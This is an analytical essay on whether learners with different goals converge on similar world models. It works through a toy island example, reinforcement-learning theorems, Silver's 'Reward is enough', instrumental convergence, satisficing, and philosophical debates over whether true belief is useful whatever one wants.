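# Do Different Goals Lead to the Same Knowledge? The Argument for Goal-Independent World Models

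## What it means for a world model to be independent of goals

A world model is information inside an agent that could be used to predict the consequences of actions and events. A rat that has learned where the arms of a maze lead has a world model, and so does a robot with an onboard physics simulator. Control engineers and AI researchers have worked with such models for decades, and psychologists study the ones in people's heads.

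Anyone who wants to get a lot done in a complicated world has to know a good deal about objects, causes and other agents, whatever their goals. The argument for goal-independent world models is that if nearly every goal requires nearly the same knowledge, capable learners should end up with similar models of the world even when they want quite different things. But nobody can model everything, and a learner with limited memory or time attends to what its goals require. A botanist and a surveyor who walk the same hillside, for example, will record different things.

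These observations clash less than they seem to, because "independent of goals" has several meanings. The notebooks may never contradict each other and still share very little content. Distinguishing these meanings requires a few terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how a system learns to act from trial, error and reward.

### Two agents on an island

Picture an island with a beach and a hut, and two agents that take turns living there. The collector gathers pebbles. The cleaner keeps the hut's kitchen clean. (The pebbles come from *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver and colleagues, where they illustrate how much a narrow goal might demand.)

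An *agent* is a system that observes and acts, and its *environment* is everything outside it that its actions may affect. A *state* describes the environment at one moment. On the island three facts make up the state: whether the tide is low or high, how many pebbles lie in the pile, and whether the kitchen is clean. Each hour the agent searches the beach, scrubs the kitchen or rests. Searching adds a pebble to the pile at low tide and does nothing at high tide. Scrubbing takes water from a channel that fills only at high tide, and a scrubbed kitchen is sooty again an hour later. The tide turns with probability 0.2 each hour, whatever the agent does. (Real tides keep a timetable; this one doesn't.)

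These rules make up the island's *transition function*, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$, given the present state $s$ and the action $a$. It does not depend on anyone's goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define an environment this way, by its states, actions and transition function, with no reward. Separating the world from goals is mathematically convenient, but it isn't evidence that learners also separate them.

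A *goal* is what the agent is trying to bring about. In formal work a *reward function*, which scores states or actions, stands in for it. The collector gets 1 for each search at low tide, the cleaner gets 1 for each scrub at high tide, and everything else earns nothing. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, such as "search when the tide is low, otherwise rest". The *value function* of a policy is the total future reward to expect from each state, usually with later rewards counting for less. If each hour of delay shrinks a reward by a factor of 0.9, the collector's values satisfy

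$$V(\text{low}) = 1 + 0.9\,[0.8\,V(\text{low}) + 0.2\,V(\text{high})]$$
$$V(\text{high}) = 0.9\,[0.2\,V(\text{low}) + 0.8\,V(\text{high})]$$

which gives about 6.1 at low tide and 3.9 at high tide. For the cleaner the numbers change places. One transition function thus yields two opposite value functions, and an agent that has learned only values has learned the island and its own goal mixed together.

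Engineers adjust a learning system to raise or lower a quantity called its *training objective*. The system may or may not end up pursuing that quantity as a goal of its own, so training objectives are worth distinguishing from goals.

### Models that are stored and models that are implied

The term "world model" is used loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds it applied to learned simulators, video generators and much else, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives a narrower core definition, a mapping from a state and an action to the next state. Richens and colleagues use a stricter one still, an approximation $\hat{P}$ of the transition function in which every probability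 is within some error $\epsilon$ of the true one. Zhu notes that a model can leave out most of the world and still meet the broad definition, which matters a great deal when comparing two agents' models.

Some agents store their model explicitly. Such a cleaner has a table of the island's rules and, before acting, uses it to simulate how the hours ahead could go. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) contrasts these models with implicit ones, where the predictive structure is contained in a learned representation and no separate component computes the next state.

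A model can also be only implicit in an agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues recover transition probabilities from an agent's choices alone. On the island, their method would roughly involve giving the agent a goal with two ways to win, where the tide turns either in at most $k$ of the next 100 hours or in more than $k$. The agent's first action commits it to one or the other. A competent agent picks the likelier one, so its choice switches as $k$ rises. If it switches near 20, the agent is acting on a probability of about 0.2. The policy contains this information whether or not the agent ever uses it to plan.

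On paper, an agent can keep its predictions apart from its goal altogether. AIXI is an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action in cycle $k$ of a life of $m$ cycles as one line,

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

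where $o$ and $r$ are observations and rewards. The rightmost sum does the predicting. It runs over every program $q$ that, fed the agent's actions on a universal computer $U$, would output the observations and rewards in question, and it halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length $\ell(q)$, so that simpler worlds count for more. The result is a weighted mixture of all computable environments. The goal enters only through the square bracket, the total of future rewards, which AIXI consults when it chooses an action. (The mixture does forecast rewards, but as one more thing the environment puts out.) Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that other utility functions can take the bracket's place over the same kind of belief distribution.

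AIXI shows only that separation is conceivable for an agent with unlimited computation. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, stress that AIXI is uncomputable, and an agent built on its plan would have to be larger than the environment it models. Unlimited computation also doesn't force an agent to separate its world model from its goals. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe another idealized agent, AIQI, which has no model of its environment and learns only about reward. It predicts how much reward will follow each available action and, apart from some random exploration, takes the action with the highest prediction. Under their assumptions, it gets arbitrarily close to optimal in the long run.

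### Four senses of independence

Two models are in *agreement* if they make the same predictions wherever both make one. A collector and a cleaner that both put the chance of the tide turning at 0.2 agree about the tide. If the collector, which benefits from low tide, puts the chance of the low tide ending at 0.05 while the cleaner stays at 0.2, they no longer agree. In this case they disagree because the collector's goal has biased its forecast.

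*Coverage* is which parts of the world a model describes, and in how much detail. Suppose the island were larger, with forty coves and a kitchen full of pots. If both agents had surveyed every cove and pot, their models would have the same coverage, even if one agent only ever wanted pebbles. Their coverage would differ almost as much as possible if one agent were a collector that knew which coves hold pebbles but saw the hut only as a brown box, and the other were a cleaner that knew which pots burn but saw the shore only as a wet edge.

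Yet this collector and this cleaner may agree perfectly, because the collector predicts nothing about pots that the cleaner could contradict. Two models can be consistent without covering the same subjects, and if they have no subject in common, they cannot disagree. Finding that two agents' models are consistent is therefore rather weak evidence that the models are alike.

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) give a sharper example in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. A hidden switch is on or off. One action resets it at random, another holds it where it is, and the agent gets a noisy reading after either one. A model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because each further hold brings another reading and so another possible level of confidence about the switch. When the switch is coupled to a simple controller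 that never holds more than twice before resetting, a model restricted to what this controller does needs only five states, plus one that marks questions outside its range. The small model's predictions all match those of the infinite one.

An agent's actions depend on its goals, so agents with different goals could each learn a small, accurate model of a different part of the environment. This could happen even with AIXI. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it never takes. Two copies of AIXI with different rewards could therefore end up with different gaps in what they can predict.

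Models have *shared concepts* when they divide the world into the same variables and categories. If a collector and a cleaner both have models with a tide variable that can be low or high, they share that concept, though they could still disagree about how often the tide changes. But the cleaner's model might instead divide the tide into four phases (rising, full, falling and slack) and still make the same predictions as the collector's about wet sand and water in the channel. The two agents would then agree about everything they can observe without having shared concepts. *Natural Latents* (2025) starts from this possibility, with two Bayesian agents who learn models that make identical predictions about the observable variables but may use completely different hidden variables to explain them.

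The remaining sense is *reusability*, which means that a model learned for one goal serves another without relearning. If the collector and the cleaner swap jobs and each has an explicit table of the island's rules, each can replace its old reward function with the new one and plan again. Oh presents this as a main advantage of world models, since a system that learns by reward alone must relearn its policy for every new task. If the two agents have learned only "search when the sand is dry" and "scrub when the channel is full", neither can use what it learned in its new job. In an intermediate case, the collector that knows forty coves can reuse what it knows of the tides but has to learn the pots from scratch. Reusability therefore requires coverage, but only of what the new goal depends on, and the two agents' models don't have to resemble each other.

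### One agent with many goals, or many agents with one goal each

Whether a single agent with many goals needs a single general model is a different question from whether many agents, each with one goal, arrive at the same model. People often confuse the two, and it is easy to mistake a yes to one for a yes to the other.

Several theorems concern a single agent that faces many goals, like a handyman on the island who gets a new order every morning, such as collecting pebbles, cleaning the kitchen or betting on the tides. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have a model of its environment, even if that model is only implicit in its policy. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and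 see only part of their surroundings. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reaches a similar conclusion for agents that perform well on average over a distribution of tasks. Each theorem compares the agent's model with the true environment.

The argument for goal-independent world models is about learners with different goals, and the handyman theorems do not show that such learners converge. Two handymen who each get every probability right to within $\epsilon$ can differ from each other by at most $2\epsilon$, so they do converge, but they have the same long list of goals. The collector has only one goal, and its best policy is to search at low tide whether the tide turns with probability 0.2 or 0.4. It therefore has no need to learn the probability, and nobody could infer it from the collector's behaviour. Similarly, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals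 never reach beyond the next step can act optimally while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

The theorems might carry over if a single goal is complex enough. If a better beach is three hours away by boat, the collector has to judge whether low tide will outlast the crossing, and for that it needs something close to the 0.2 after all. With enough complications like this, a collector that only ever pursues pebbles has as varied a list of tasks as a handyman. A defender of the argument has to show that ordinary goals in a rich world are this complex, and that the cleaner's tasks would teach it much the same things as the collector's tasks teach the collector.

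## The argument, premise by premise

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), by four researchers at the AI company DeepMind, makes a well-known case that a simple goal can require wide knowledge. Its first example is a squirrel that wants only to avoid hunger. In a real wood, the squirrel has to recognize good nuts, handle them on branches and in soil, choose where to hide them, remember the hiding places, and bluff other squirrels who might steal them. The second example is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. It has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones through clutter, glare and dried-on food, follow conversations to predict the next mess, and persuade young children to make less mess.

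Silver and colleagues expect perception, planning, language and other abilities to appear without being rewarded directly, because an agent in a complicated environment can't earn much reward without them. This is a stronger claim than saying that a learner can acquire a particular ability when rewarded for it, for example for each object it names correctly. Their most extreme example, on which the island's collector is based, is an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble. To do very well, it may need to classify pebbles, find the right beaches, understand how waves and tides move stones, persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, and perhaps found a company to collect them.

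If that is right, the choice of reward should matter less than it seems to. A squirrel that wanted to survive as long as possible, avoid pain or have many offspring would still have to see, move and handle things. So would a kitchen robot that maximized its owner's healthy eating instead of cleanliness. Silver and colleagues conclude that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward.

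Their case rests mostly on examples like these, but they also point to some trained systems. The main one is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward before the final move. It learned to play new openings, weigh local fights by their effect on the whole board, and play safe when ahead, though it got no separate reward for any of these. So a sparse reward can produce a good deal of knowledge, at least in Go. But AlphaZero always played to win, so its success isn't evidence of what it would have learned from another goal.

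### Learning before knowing what pays

A newcomer to the island finds a coin in the hut on some evenings and doesn't know why. The coin might be for pebbles, for the clean kitchen, or for resting at high tide, or it might have nothing to do with what the newcomer did. Until it works out why, it has reason to keep notes on everything. A second newcomer, whose coins come for something else, has reason to keep much the same notes.

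In *Convergence Towards World-Models* (2022), Thane Ruthenis turns this into a general mechanism meant to cover anything that feedback shapes, including a neural network in training, an evolving species and a company in a market. In the model, the environment is a network of variables, and each variable takes its next value from the current values of a few others, its "parents". The learner can read some variables and set some. After acting, it gets a score that depends on certain reward variables. It starts with no information about the network or about which variables determine the score.

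How much the learner has to know depends on how far its actions are from the reward. If it sets the reward variable directly, it only has to find the right setting. If the reward variable is one step downstream, its other parents also affect the result, and the best action depends on them too. Two steps downstream, the parents of those parents matter as well. Suppose every variable has three parents, and no two variables have a parent in common. Then the best action depends on $3^n - 1$ other present values when the reward is $n$ steps away, which is 2 values for one step, 8 for two steps and 59,048 for ten. In practice the number can be much smaller. Ruthenis notes that many influences may cancel out, so that a high-level summary is enough. (A sailor has to know the wind but can ignore the molecules.)

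At first the learner can only try random rules of the form "if I see this, do that". To improve on them, the learner, or whatever adjusts it, has to work out which rules earned the score. Any method that does this links observations and actions to results, so it captures something about how the environment works. As the learner's map of the network extends beyond what it can see and touch, it can form rules about things it can't observe directly. Since it doesn't know which correlations its score depends on, it benefits from learning as many as it can. Ruthenis suggests that, given unlimited time, the map may come to cover the whole environment.

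This explains well why learners with different goals might start out alike, but it is less convincing about how they end up. A reader points out in a comment on the essay that the mechanism applies mainly when the learner doesn't know in advance what information it will need. If it always needs the same piece of information, it can ignore everything else. For example, once the newcomer realizes that the coins are for pebbles, it can stop learning about the kitchen unless the kitchen is relevant to pebbles.

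A learner may also stop learning early. Ruthenis describes how a rule that controls a good stand-in for the reward can become so well established that a better rule never displaces it. A collector that has done well for years by searching wherever gulls gather might never learn how the gulls and the pebbles are related, and its map would leave that connection out.

An agent that can reason about its own future has a further motive to learn. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that certain intermediate aims improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One of these aims is to reason better, because better reasoning leads to better decisions, which help with nearly any goal. For similar reasons, agents will tend to value many kinds of information.

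Bostrom allows many exceptions. Information that will never affect an agent's decisions has no instrumental value to it. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for knowledge of its own. Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire and resources to store, so an agent may prefer to have less of it. Some agents want to remain ignorant of certain facts, and others do better if their partners or rivals can see that they don't know something. Even inconsistent beliefs about probabilities do little harm to an agent that never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that gives up knowledge. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

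At the other extreme, Bostrom argues, an agent would value better cognition very highly if it had fairly unbounded goals and was in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it liked. But two agents can both want to think better and still study different subjects, so the case for seeking general cognitive ability is quite a bit stronger than the case for learning any particular body of facts.

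### Four premises and two conclusions

Put together, these ideas give an argument with four premises:

1. Demand: in a rich environment, almost any goal requires a great deal of knowledge.
2. Overlap: different goals require mostly the same knowledge.
3. Acquisition: learners that succeed at their goals acquire the knowledge those goals require.
4. Affordability: these learners have the capacity to acquire and keep it.

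The conclusion is that successful learners in the same environment end up with similar world models, whatever their goals. In the weak form, they share much of their knowledge. In the strong form, their models are the same.

Demand alone doesn't establish overlap, because two agents that both know a great deal are only certain to share much of it if each knows a large fraction of what there is to know. Suppose an environment contains a fixed stock of facts and each of two goals requires 80% of them. Then the goals have at least 60% of the facts in common, and each agent shares at least three quarters of its knowledge with the other. But if each goal requires 40% of the facts, the two may have none in common. In a world as rich as the real one, any agent knows a tiny fraction of what there is to know, so overlap needs a separate argument. That argument would have to be that some facts are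 useful for nearly every goal. The fact that unsupported things fall is a good candidate, whereas the location of a particular cove is useful for only a few goals.

"Requires" is also ambiguous. It could mean that an agent can't succeed without a piece of knowledge, or only that the knowledge helps. Everything on the pebble list would help, but a collector that is good at persuading people could gather as many pebbles as one that quarries well, without either needing the other's skill. If two agents with the same goal can succeed by knowing different things, then success is a poor guide to what an agent knows.

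The acquisition premise also relies on a broad definition of knowledge. Silver and colleagues count any information inside the agent as knowledge, including the parameters it uses to select actions or predict reward. By this definition, a kitchen robot could have all the knowledge it needs in the form of habits. The premise doesn't establish that anyone could get predictions out of those habits or use them for another goal.

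The argument is mainly about coverage, one of the four senses of goal-independence. Two learners with accurate predictions will agree wherever their predictions overlap, and each can use the other's model for its own goal as far as that model's coverage extends. But none of the premises concerns shared concepts. Two learners could know the same facts and sort them into different categories, as in the two-phase and four-phase models of the tide. So if "the same" in the strong conclusion includes the same categories, the argument needs a fifth premise.

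### Lives that need little knowledge

The tick poses a challenge to the demand premise. In *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934) describes how the female, after mating, climbs to the tip of a twig, guided by her light-sensitive skin because she has no eyes. She waits until she smells butyric acid, which comes from the skin glands of all mammals, and then lets go. If she lands on something warm, she searches for a hairless spot and burrows in. If it is cold, she climbs up again. She has no sense of taste, and in experiments with artificial membranes ticks would drink any liquid of the right temperature. After this one meal she drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies.

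The tick may live in the same wood as the squirrel, with the same weather and the same passing animals, but almost none of this affects what she does. In a newer translation of the book, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, von Uexküll compares her to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake. He describes an animal's world as a piece cut out of its surroundings.

The tick counts against the demand premise even though she inherits her few cues rather than learning them. The premise is about how much knowledge a goal takes, wherever the knowledge comes from, and the tick gets by on very little. She is an especially awkward case for Silver and colleagues, who suggest that reproductive success can be seen as a reward that drove the emergence of natural intelligence, because the same reward also produced ticks. An agent can therefore have a rich environment and a demanding-sounding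 goal without needing a rich model, since its body and way of life also affect what it needs.

In 1956 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon imagined a creature that is a little more active. It needs only food, which lies in small heaps scattered at random over a bare plain. It can see a short way, and it can go for some time between meals. Suppose one place in a thousand has food, each step brings a hundred new places into view, and the creature can take a hundred steps before it starves. The chance that it sees no food in those hundred steps is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 1 in 22,000. The creature can therefore nearly always survive without a map by wandering at random and walking to the first heap it sees.

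Simon used creatures like this to argue that organisms "satisfice", or settle for what is good enough rather than look for the best. Miłkowski (2016) explains in *Models of Environment* that the structure of the environment was one of the most important factors in this account. If food is a hundred times rarer, the same creature has about a 90% chance of seeing none before it starves. It then needs better eyes or straighter paths, and it would benefit from learning where food tends to be. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the creature's search, shows that vision and fairly direct movement are important where food is scarce. So the demand premise does get some support, but only where getting by is hard.

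Giving the creature more needs doesn't necessarily change much. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, notes that an organism can meet any number of needs one after another, as long as they take up only a small part of its time and each arises early enough. He adds that an organism may stop pursuing a goal when it has achieved it, achieved it well enough, used up the time it was willing to spend, or tried a set of methods without success. A collector that stops when its pile looks big enough has no reason to learn how to make it bigger.

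Some goals can be achieved almost at once, such as putting a single pebble on the pile, but an agent may keep working even on a goal like this. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. If it maximizes expected utility, then after making them it might use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification, because each check makes success slightly more certain. It would continue as long as it had no better use for those resources. A satisficer with the same goal would count the paperclips once or twice and stop. How much an agent has to know therefore depends on how it pursues its goal as well as on what the goal is.

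Deadlines also matter. Suppose an agent gets +1 for each round pebble that it collects from one particular beach between noon and one o'clock, and suppose it comes into existence at noon. It has to recognize pebbles, walk and bend down. It could invent a rake that doubles its speed, but this would pay only if the invention took less than half an hour, since otherwise it would lose more pebbles than it gained. With a year to collect, the same rake would be worth anything up to six months' work. The long list of things a pebble collector might need to know consists largely of investments like the rake, and an hour is too short for most of them. (An agent that exists for years before noon is another matter. It could spend the whole time preparing.)

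### What "almost any goal" means

Defenders of the argument can reply that it was always about open-ended goals, where more is always better, and about agents that pursue such goals to a high level. On this view, Simon's creature doesn't count against the argument because it is only trying to stay alive. The tick does well enough by a tick's standards, but one that wanted as many descendants as possible, and had the body and brain to pursue that goal, would gain a lot from knowing where deer sleep.

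This seems right to me as a reading of the pebble example, and it makes the demand premise much more plausible.

If "open-ended" just means "such that a lot of knowledge helps", the premise is merely true by definition. To avoid this, a defender has to identify open-ended goals by some other feature, such as a reward with no deadline or ceiling, and then show that these goals do demand wide knowledge.

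The phrase "almost any goal" also becomes harder to justify, because listing goals can't settle whether open-ended or limited ones are more common. There are infinitely many of both. The open-ended goal of collecting pebbles has endless limited versions, such as collecting them until one o'clock or until two o'clock, which makes open-ended goals look rare. But if someone starts with one goal that has a deadline and then lists open-ended goals, such as collecting pebbles, shells or driftwood, goals with deadlines look rare.

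The argument does not specify a probability distribution over goals. Ruthenis opens with a result about power-seeking that does refer to one, since power-seeking is defined as a tendency to move towards states with the best average outcome across "some distribution of reward functions". The choice of distribution can determine whether most goals require the same knowledge. Take a world with ten yes-or-no facts, and therefore 1,024 possible states. One way to draw a goal at random is to flip a coin for every state and reward the agent in the states that come up heads. A given fact is then irrelevant to the reward only if all 512 pairs of states that differ in just that fact get matching flips, which has a probability of $2^{-512}$. Practically every goal therefore depends on all ten facts. Another way is to pick one fact at random and reward the agent whenever it is true. Every goal then depends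 directly on a single fact, and the agent needs to know about the other nine only if they affect that one.

Under the coin-flip distribution, the demand premise is nearly trivial, but the goals are meaningless, and no animal or engineer would have them. Under the single-fact distribution, the goals look more familiar, and whether the premise holds depends on how closely facts about the world are connected. Neither distribution is a serious model of the goals that evolution produces or that people give to machines. Bostrom introduces his thesis as applying to almost any final goal, but his more careful formal statement covers only a wide range of them. The argument for goal-independent world models would be better limited, in the same way, to the claim that a wide range of open-ended goals, pursued to a high level, require a great deal of knowledge.

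### Shared abilities and shared knowledge

Even for ambitious agents, the argument still depends on different goals requiring overlapping knowledge and on agents having the capacity to learn it. A passage in *Reward is enough* seems to count against this. Silver and colleagues write that in rich environments there is far more to know than an agent can hold. In their example, an early human born in the Arctic has to know about polar bears, glaciers and building with ice, while one born in Africa has to know about lions, savannah and building with mud. Later events make the knowledge people need differ even more, as they take up hunting or farming, face locusts or war, or lose their sight or hearing. Nobody can hold the knowledge for all these lives, so each person has to learn what their own life requires.

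The passage explains why agents need to learn and can't be born knowing everything. It isn't direct evidence that different goals produce different knowledge, because the Arctic and African agents differ in their surroundings, not their reward. AlphaZero is a similar case. DeepMind applied the same algorithm to Go and chess, with the aim of winning in both, but in chess it learned about piece mobility and king safety, which have no place in Go.

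But the point about capacity also applies to goals. An agent is *bounded* if its memory, computation, time or data are too limited to represent its whole environment. Such an agent has to leave things out, and if it leaves out what is least useful to it, its goals will affect what it keeps. Silver and colleagues mention that a miner may need language about the stability of rocks and a farmer language about the fertility of soil, and that talking about farming takes time away from doing it. Goals also affect what an agent experiences. Even if the miner and the farmer live in the same valley, the miner spends the day underground and the farmer in a field.

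*Reward is enough* does not contradict itself, because its claim of robustness is about abilities, such as perceiving, remembering, planning and learning, rather than information, such as where the lions drink. A lawyer and a doctor can both read difficult books quickly, and that shared ability let them learn different things. Similarly, the collector and the cleaner may both be excellent at building world models and still build models that have little in common.

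The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. Anyone who can catch a ball has some information about how balls move, and Arctic and African hunters would both know that wounded animals are dangerous, that tracks fade and that other people can lie. The weak conclusion depends on general knowledge of this sort. The squirrel and robot examples make it plausible that there is a good deal of it, but Silver and colleagues don't estimate how much. Their remarks about capacity count heavily against the strong conclusion, because if no agent can hold more than a small part of what might be worth knowing, two agents will have the same model only if they choose the same small part.

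Agents with different bodies are even less likely to need the same knowledge. *The Concept of the Environment* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) discusses an older idea from Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell, that a theory describes the world only in terms of the differences that matter to a particular agent. On this view, agents with different senses and possible actions face different task environments, even if their surroundings and goals are identical. A tick and a squirrel that both wanted only offspring would still need to know different things. A fair version of the overlap premise therefore has to hold bodies and surroundings fixed and vary only the goal.

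### Whether the hypothesis can be tested

Herbert Roitblat, a psychologist and AI researcher, thinks all this is too vague to be worth much. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), he objects that the reward hypothesis is circular. Silver and colleagues understand intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and they measure success by reward. He compares explaining intelligence by reward maximization to the degree candidate's answer in Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

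Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among options that already exist. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. AlphaZero did not have to discover that it was playing a game or that players take turns. Its designers gave it the rules, a way to search through possible moves, and a network that takes in a board position and outputs probabilities for moves. On this view, much of AlphaZero's success is due to the people who set up the problem.

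The second objection is partly based on a misunderstanding, because Silver and colleagues say that some environments demand innate knowledge. A newborn gazelle, for example, has to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn anything. They also only conjecture that powerful learners will become intelligent in complex environments. They don't guarantee how fast this would happen, and they admit that one can construct environments where learning fails.

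The charge of circularity is harder to dismiss. The claim that a robot must understand speech to keep a kitchen very clean isn't true by definition, since a robot that kept one spotless without understanding anything anyone said would refute it. But the general hypothesis is difficult to refute, because whenever an expected ability fails to appear, a defender can say that the environment didn't demand it or that the learner wasn't good enough. The tick shows how easy this is. Without some independent way to tell what an environment demands, Roitblat is right that hardly any observation could count against the hypothesis.

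One version of the overlap premise avoids this trouble. An experimenter could train several learners in one environment, with the same senses, actions, capacity and learning method but different rewards. Once they all perform well, the experimenter could test how well each predicts things that matter only to the others, such as how well the collectors predict soot. If the collectors did no better on soot than untrained learners, the overlap premise would fail in that environment.

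Roitblat's point about AlphaZero suggests that the comparison should include untrained copies and, ideally, learners of quite different designs. Learners that share a design may resemble each other because their designers built the resemblance in. The experimenter would also have to record what each learner had seen, because a collector that knows nothing about soot may have had no use for the information or may never have gone into the kitchen.

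## Whether truth and information are useful whatever one wants

If true beliefs were useful to every agent, whatever it wanted, then even a collector that seems no worse off for knowing nothing about soot would have some reason to learn about it. The overlap premise would then no longer depend on lists of examples. Philosophers have argued since the early 1990s about whether truth is useful in this way. Decision theorists have proved theorems about a closely related question, which concerns information.

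### Choosing a toaster

In *Epistemic Normativity*, the philosopher Hilary Kornblith (1993) wants to explain why anyone, whatever their goals, should care whether their beliefs are justified. He doesn't think it helps to point out that "justified" is a word of praise, because another culture might praise quite different beliefs. He also doesn't think that all people share a particular goal, such as doing science or controlling nature, that would give them a reason to care.

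His example is a choice between two toasters. The buyer works out what would follow from buying each one, decides how much those results matter, and does some arithmetic. Every step relies on beliefs. If the buyer is wrong about the toasters, or about what matters to them, or about the sums, the toaster with the higher score may be the worse one by the buyer's own standards. This is true whether the buyer wants toast, happiness or the admiration of guests. Anyone who weighs up options therefore has a practical reason to want a mind that tends to get things right, even if they care nothing for truth as such. (Kornblith allows that other qualities matter too. A perfectly accurate mind that couldn't finish its calculations in time would be of little use.)

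Kornblith was replying to Stephen Stich, who thinks that most people, on reflection, would find no special value in true belief. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1991), a summary of part of his 1990 book, Stich imagines a powerful genie who offers to change how our minds work so that we have more true beliefs and fewer false ones. He doesn't find the offer especially tempting. On his account, a belief is a brain state, and whether it counts as true depends on how we map brain states to possible facts. Many other mappings are possible. Under the usual one, the belief that Thales drank water is about H₂O. Under another, it is about either H₂O or XYZ, an imaginary liquid that philosophers use as a double for water, so the belief may be "TRUE\*" without being true. Stich argues that we inherited our mapping by cultural accident, and that it would be surprising if it were the most useful one.

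He also gives a more practical example, in which Harry has a morning flight that will crash. If Harry knows the correct departure time, he will catch the plane and die, but if he thinks it leaves an hour later, he will miss it and live. We can define a property that is just like truth except that the false belief about the departure time has it and the true one doesn't. Harry would be better off with beliefs that have this property than with true beliefs.

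Neither example seriously weakens the claim that truth is useful. *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (2010) shares Stich's conclusion, but points out that a moped isn't useless just because there are faster ways to get to work. And Harry has no way to aim for the beliefs that would save him. In *The Value of Truth*, the philosopher Barry Loewer (1993) notes that if Harry learned he would be better off with the wrong departure time, he would in effect have learned that the plane was going to crash, which is a truth he could use.

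The XYZ example suggests, though, that usefulness may push people towards accurate predictions without pushing them towards the same categories. If there is no XYZ anywhere Harry might go, a person who thinks in terms of "H₂O or XYZ" will drink, wash and sail exactly as well as one who thinks in terms of H₂O.

According to Kornblith, Stich himself proposes judging ways of thinking by how likely they are to bring about whatever the thinker values, such as health, happiness or their children's welfare. Kornblith replies that this would be self-defeating, because a mind designed to produce happy beliefs would choose the toaster that is most pleasant to believe in, which needn't be the one that makes its owner happiest.

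This reply assumes that a mind serving happiness would have mostly false beliefs. In *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, McGrath sees no reason for Stich to accept that. False beliefs about the speed of oncoming cars are unlikely to serve anyone's interests, but beliefs that match what a community's leaders endorse might serve a person quite well whether or not they are true. The mind that best gets a person what they want might therefore be accurate about cars and toasters but inaccurate about politics or the person's own popularity. McGrath suggests that Kornblith could answer that people can't be accurate about some topics and inaccurate about others as it suits them, but whether they can is an empirical question.

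So Kornblith gives everyone a reason to want true beliefs, but he doesn't show that it always outweighs their other reasons. For world models, his argument mainly supports agreement, since it gives the collector and the cleaner each a reason to have true beliefs about the tide but no reason to have beliefs about the other's work.

### Truths that serve no goal

A common argument extends the point about toasters to everything else. If someone correctly believes that an action will bring about a result, and they take that action, they get the result. True beliefs about what to do are therefore useful. Sound reasoning from true beliefs leads to more true beliefs, and nearly any belief could one day be a premise in reasoning about what to do. So it is useful for nearly any belief to be true.

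*True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* lays out this argument to reject it. In practice, both steps hold only roughly. Someone who correctly believes that aspirin will cure a headache may still take a sugar pill because a prankster has refilled the bottle, and nobody reasons perfectly. The paper also argues that truth doesn't cause success even when the two go together. If one brand of hammer is sturdy and blue while its rival is fragile and yellow, blue hammers drive nails better because they are sturdy, not because they are blue. This point matters much less for predicting what learners will know than for a theory of value, because if true beliefs reliably accompany success, successful learners will tend to have them, whatever explains the connection.

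A bigger problem is that although almost any truth could be useful one day, most never will be. McGrath's example is the length of a dust bunny on his floor last Tuesday.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly made the best-known objection of this kind in 2003. Many truths serve none of a person's goals, yet a person with good evidence for one of them still seems to have a reason to believe it. If so, the reason can't come from the person's goals. *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism* (Willoughby 2023) discusses a similar case from Charles Côté-Bouchard. Max has missed the last episode of his favourite series and doesn't want to hear how it ends before he watches the repeat. A trustworthy colleague, who thinks Max has seen it, shouts across the office that character X died. Believing her seems to do nothing for Max, but the evidence still supports the belief.

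Some defenders of the instrumental view, on which we should follow the evidence because it is useful, reply that Max does have a practical reason to follow it. Mark Schroeder's theory relies on the chance that any truth will matter, as this one would if a radio competition that afternoon asked about the episode. Willoughby objects that there is also some chance that ignoring the evidence will be useful, so such chances can't explain why only following it looks reasonable. Adam Leite answers that a general policy of following the evidence serves Max's goals, even if this belief doesn't. Willoughby replies that either the policy gives Max one more ordinary practical reason in this case, or the instrumental view gives him no reason.

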